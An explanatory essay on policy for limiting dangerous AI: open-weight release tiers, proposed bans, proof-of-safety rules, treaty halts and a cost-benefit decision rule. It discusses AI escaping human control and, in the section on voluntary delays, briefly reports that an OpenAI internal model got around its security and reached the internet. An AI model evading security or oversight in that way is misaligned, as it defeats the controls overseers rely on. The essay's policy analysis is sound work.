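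The Chinese company DeepSeek has partly addressed this problem. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a three-tier policy applied separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model that is weaker in these areas than the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis and approval. In the top tier, DeepSeek must document a sufficient safety margin before it publishes the weights. When it tests models intended for release, it removes the filters that protect its hosted service. A model's tier still depends on what other developers have built, but DeepSeek measures the top tier's safety margin against its own limits on acceptable risk.

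The time available to find a safeguard also depends on how quickly other developers catch up. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, a dangerous cyber capability that appears in a closed model will be available to download within about seven months. By comparison, the example contest for verifying data centres would have taken two years.

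### Would a ban on release work?

In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that some US officials considered restricting Chinese models, and that companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed a letter against restrictions. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet.

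Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never asked for one. He worries most about authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States has, and banning American businesses from using these models would not stop them. A ban would also do nothing about his second concern, cyberattacks and biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In the decision rule, e would be close to zero for such a ban.

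But Amodei also doubts the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, somebody with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to use the results to judge how dangerous each one is. Amodei says this testing would have to be global to be effective.

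Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, goes further in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) and would ban any model that fails such a test. Critics answer that copies spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He points out that most people get weights from a few large websites or run the models on rented servers, and American law can reach the companies that operate them.

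Amodei and MacCarthy are discussing different limits, so both can be right. A ban on business use does little to stop criminals, while a ban on hosting would at least make the model harder to find. A hosting ban might prevent much of the harm from thousands of casual fraudsters, who would use whatever is convenient, but it would do much less against a small group planning a biological attack, because the group needs only one copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

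Limiting release also has drawbacks. Independent researchers used DeepSeek's R1 model for safety research on a system close to the state of the art, which they could not have done as freely with a closed model. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Hedlin warns that the United States will cede the field to China unless it develops safer open-weight models of its own. If a limit stops only American releases, users may turn to Chinese models, and the limit would then sacrifice the benefits of open American models without preventing much harm.

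In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) would let developers release weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They also warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. A period without disasters is informative only if unsafe models would probably have caused one by now, and earlier models may have been too weak to do so. Similarly, an unclaimed prize suggests that a mitigation is infeasible only if someone would probably have won by now were it feasible.

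### Should developers have to prove safety?

In the decision described so far, an official needs a reason to impose a limit. Some people would reverse this and require developers to show that a model is safe before they proceed. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, compares AI with nuclear power and commercial flight. Carlsmith thinks a company whose work carries a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to make a detailed case that the work is safe, and should be legally barred from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that the work meets clear standards.

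Some developers accept part of this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent evaluation of the most capable models and for a government power to block dangerous ones. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismisses their proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company decides for itself which safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if an independent body decides.

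Under such a rule, a null result would matter less than it did to the FTC. A developer without a safeguard could not proceed, so nobody would need a failed contest to justify holding a model back. A win would matter more, since it could help the developer meet the burden.

A demand for proof of safety could become a ban if nobody can supply the proof. In TIME, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory suggested allowing general AI systems only if developers can show that the risk of losing control is below, for example, 0.002 per cent a year, a threshold it takes from nuclear reactors. To show this from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about 150,000 years of operation without an incident. Nuclear engineers get around this problem by estimating how often individual components fail and combining the results. AI developers have no comparable failure rates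 for the parts of a model, so a regulator would have to accept a less precise argument or a much higher threshold.

### Restraint triggered by evidence of danger

The 0.002 per cent figure comes from a proposal for a treaty that would not restrict most AI development. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide when that point was reached. The nonprofit argued that countries should agree on the rules beforehand because a breakthrough could leave only months to react.

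IFP proposes a similar approach to AI systems that do AI research. The government would identify which activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, it would have incentives to move staff and computing power from that activity to safety research, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP acknowledges that slowing frontier AI development could delay new medicines and economic growth. But it argues that if the risks materialise and no plan exists, politicians may turn to cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

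Both plans respond to evidence of danger, whereas the FTC's warning would have responded to the lack of a remedy. An official needs both kinds of evidence. Testing a model's capabilities helps estimate H, and offering a prize for a safeguard helps estimate q. If a dangerous capability appears and a strong search has found no protection, the case for a limit is much stronger than with either finding alone.

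Critics can reasonably object that nobody knows where to set the thresholds, and that a company can move thresholds it sets itself. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answered that the industry should not be left to regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

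Since then, Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027, and it plans to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI had delayed training in September after an internal model got around its security and reached the internet. These delays show that companies can slow down voluntarily for weeks or months, but they are poor evidence that a company would do so for years while a rival caught up. This is one reason Amodei also wants legislation.

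### Halting until safety is shown

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose restricting AI development without waiting for a threshold to be crossed. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far smarter than humans would probably escape control and could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times that. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs and the use of existing models could continue. Inspectors would monitor every site with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

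The decision rule shows why an unclaimed prize would hardly affect this view. Suppose H is 10,000, because the harm includes a chance of extinction, and a halt costs 400, ten times as much as the limit considered earlier. Even a half-effective halt is then worth it unless q is above 0.92. Someone with these values would therefore support a halt even without a failed search, unless they had very strong evidence of a solution.

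But a large H doesn't justify a limit that barely works. If a halt prevents only 3 per cent of the harm, it is worth 300 at most and still costs 400. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt might give only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries might give only a couple of years unless they enforced it worldwide. They admit that their plan would give up beneficial AI and the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they consider racing ahead more dangerous.

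A halt also needs a way to end. Scher and colleagues would keep it in place until developers can proceed safely, possibly for decades, but no agreed test would show when they could. The sponsor of an alignment prize would face the same problem.

### Would others simply go ahead?

A common argument against any limit on training is that rivals might continue. Carlsmith replies with an example of two countries. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush can reduce the risk from 60 to 50 per cent by rushing too. But if it expects the rival to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent.

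With these numbers, restraint is stable if each side trusts the other to keep to it. Tools for verifying an agreement are therefore especially valuable, because they can raise e for a limit that would otherwise collapse. Carlsmith does not claim that the real numbers look like this. A government that thinks the risk is negligible would rush regardless of what its rival did.

### Could a limit delay the safeguard?

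A limit can also slow the research that would make it unnecessary. Suppose a half-effective limit costs 8 a year and stays in place until somebody develops a safeguard. If that takes five years, the limit costs 40. But if the limit halves the speed of research, the safeguard takes ten years and the limit costs 80, more than the 50 in harm it can prevent.

The size of this effect depends on what the limit covers. A ban on releasing weights could hold back outside researchers, who might otherwise find a better safeguard. Developers can reduce this problem by giving vetted researchers access first, as Casper and colleagues suggest in their discussion of staged releases. A ban on large training runs leaves existing models available for study, but some problems may appear only in more capable models.

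Carlsmith supports preparing to restrain AI development but takes objections to it seriously. A permanent shutdown of nearly all AI work would also stop the alignment research that restraint is meant to allow time for. If that research continues, somebody has to decide which projects are safe enough, and an international body with that power could itself become dangerous. Progress might also build up during a pause and then reach an unprepared society all at once.

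A limit can also speed up the search for a safeguard, as OSHA's limit on vinyl chloride did. If a company can release a model only after its safeguard passes a test, the profit from release acts as a prize, and may be far larger than anything a sponsor would offer. This incentive exists only if the test is public and companies can count on being allowed to release a model whose safeguard passes.
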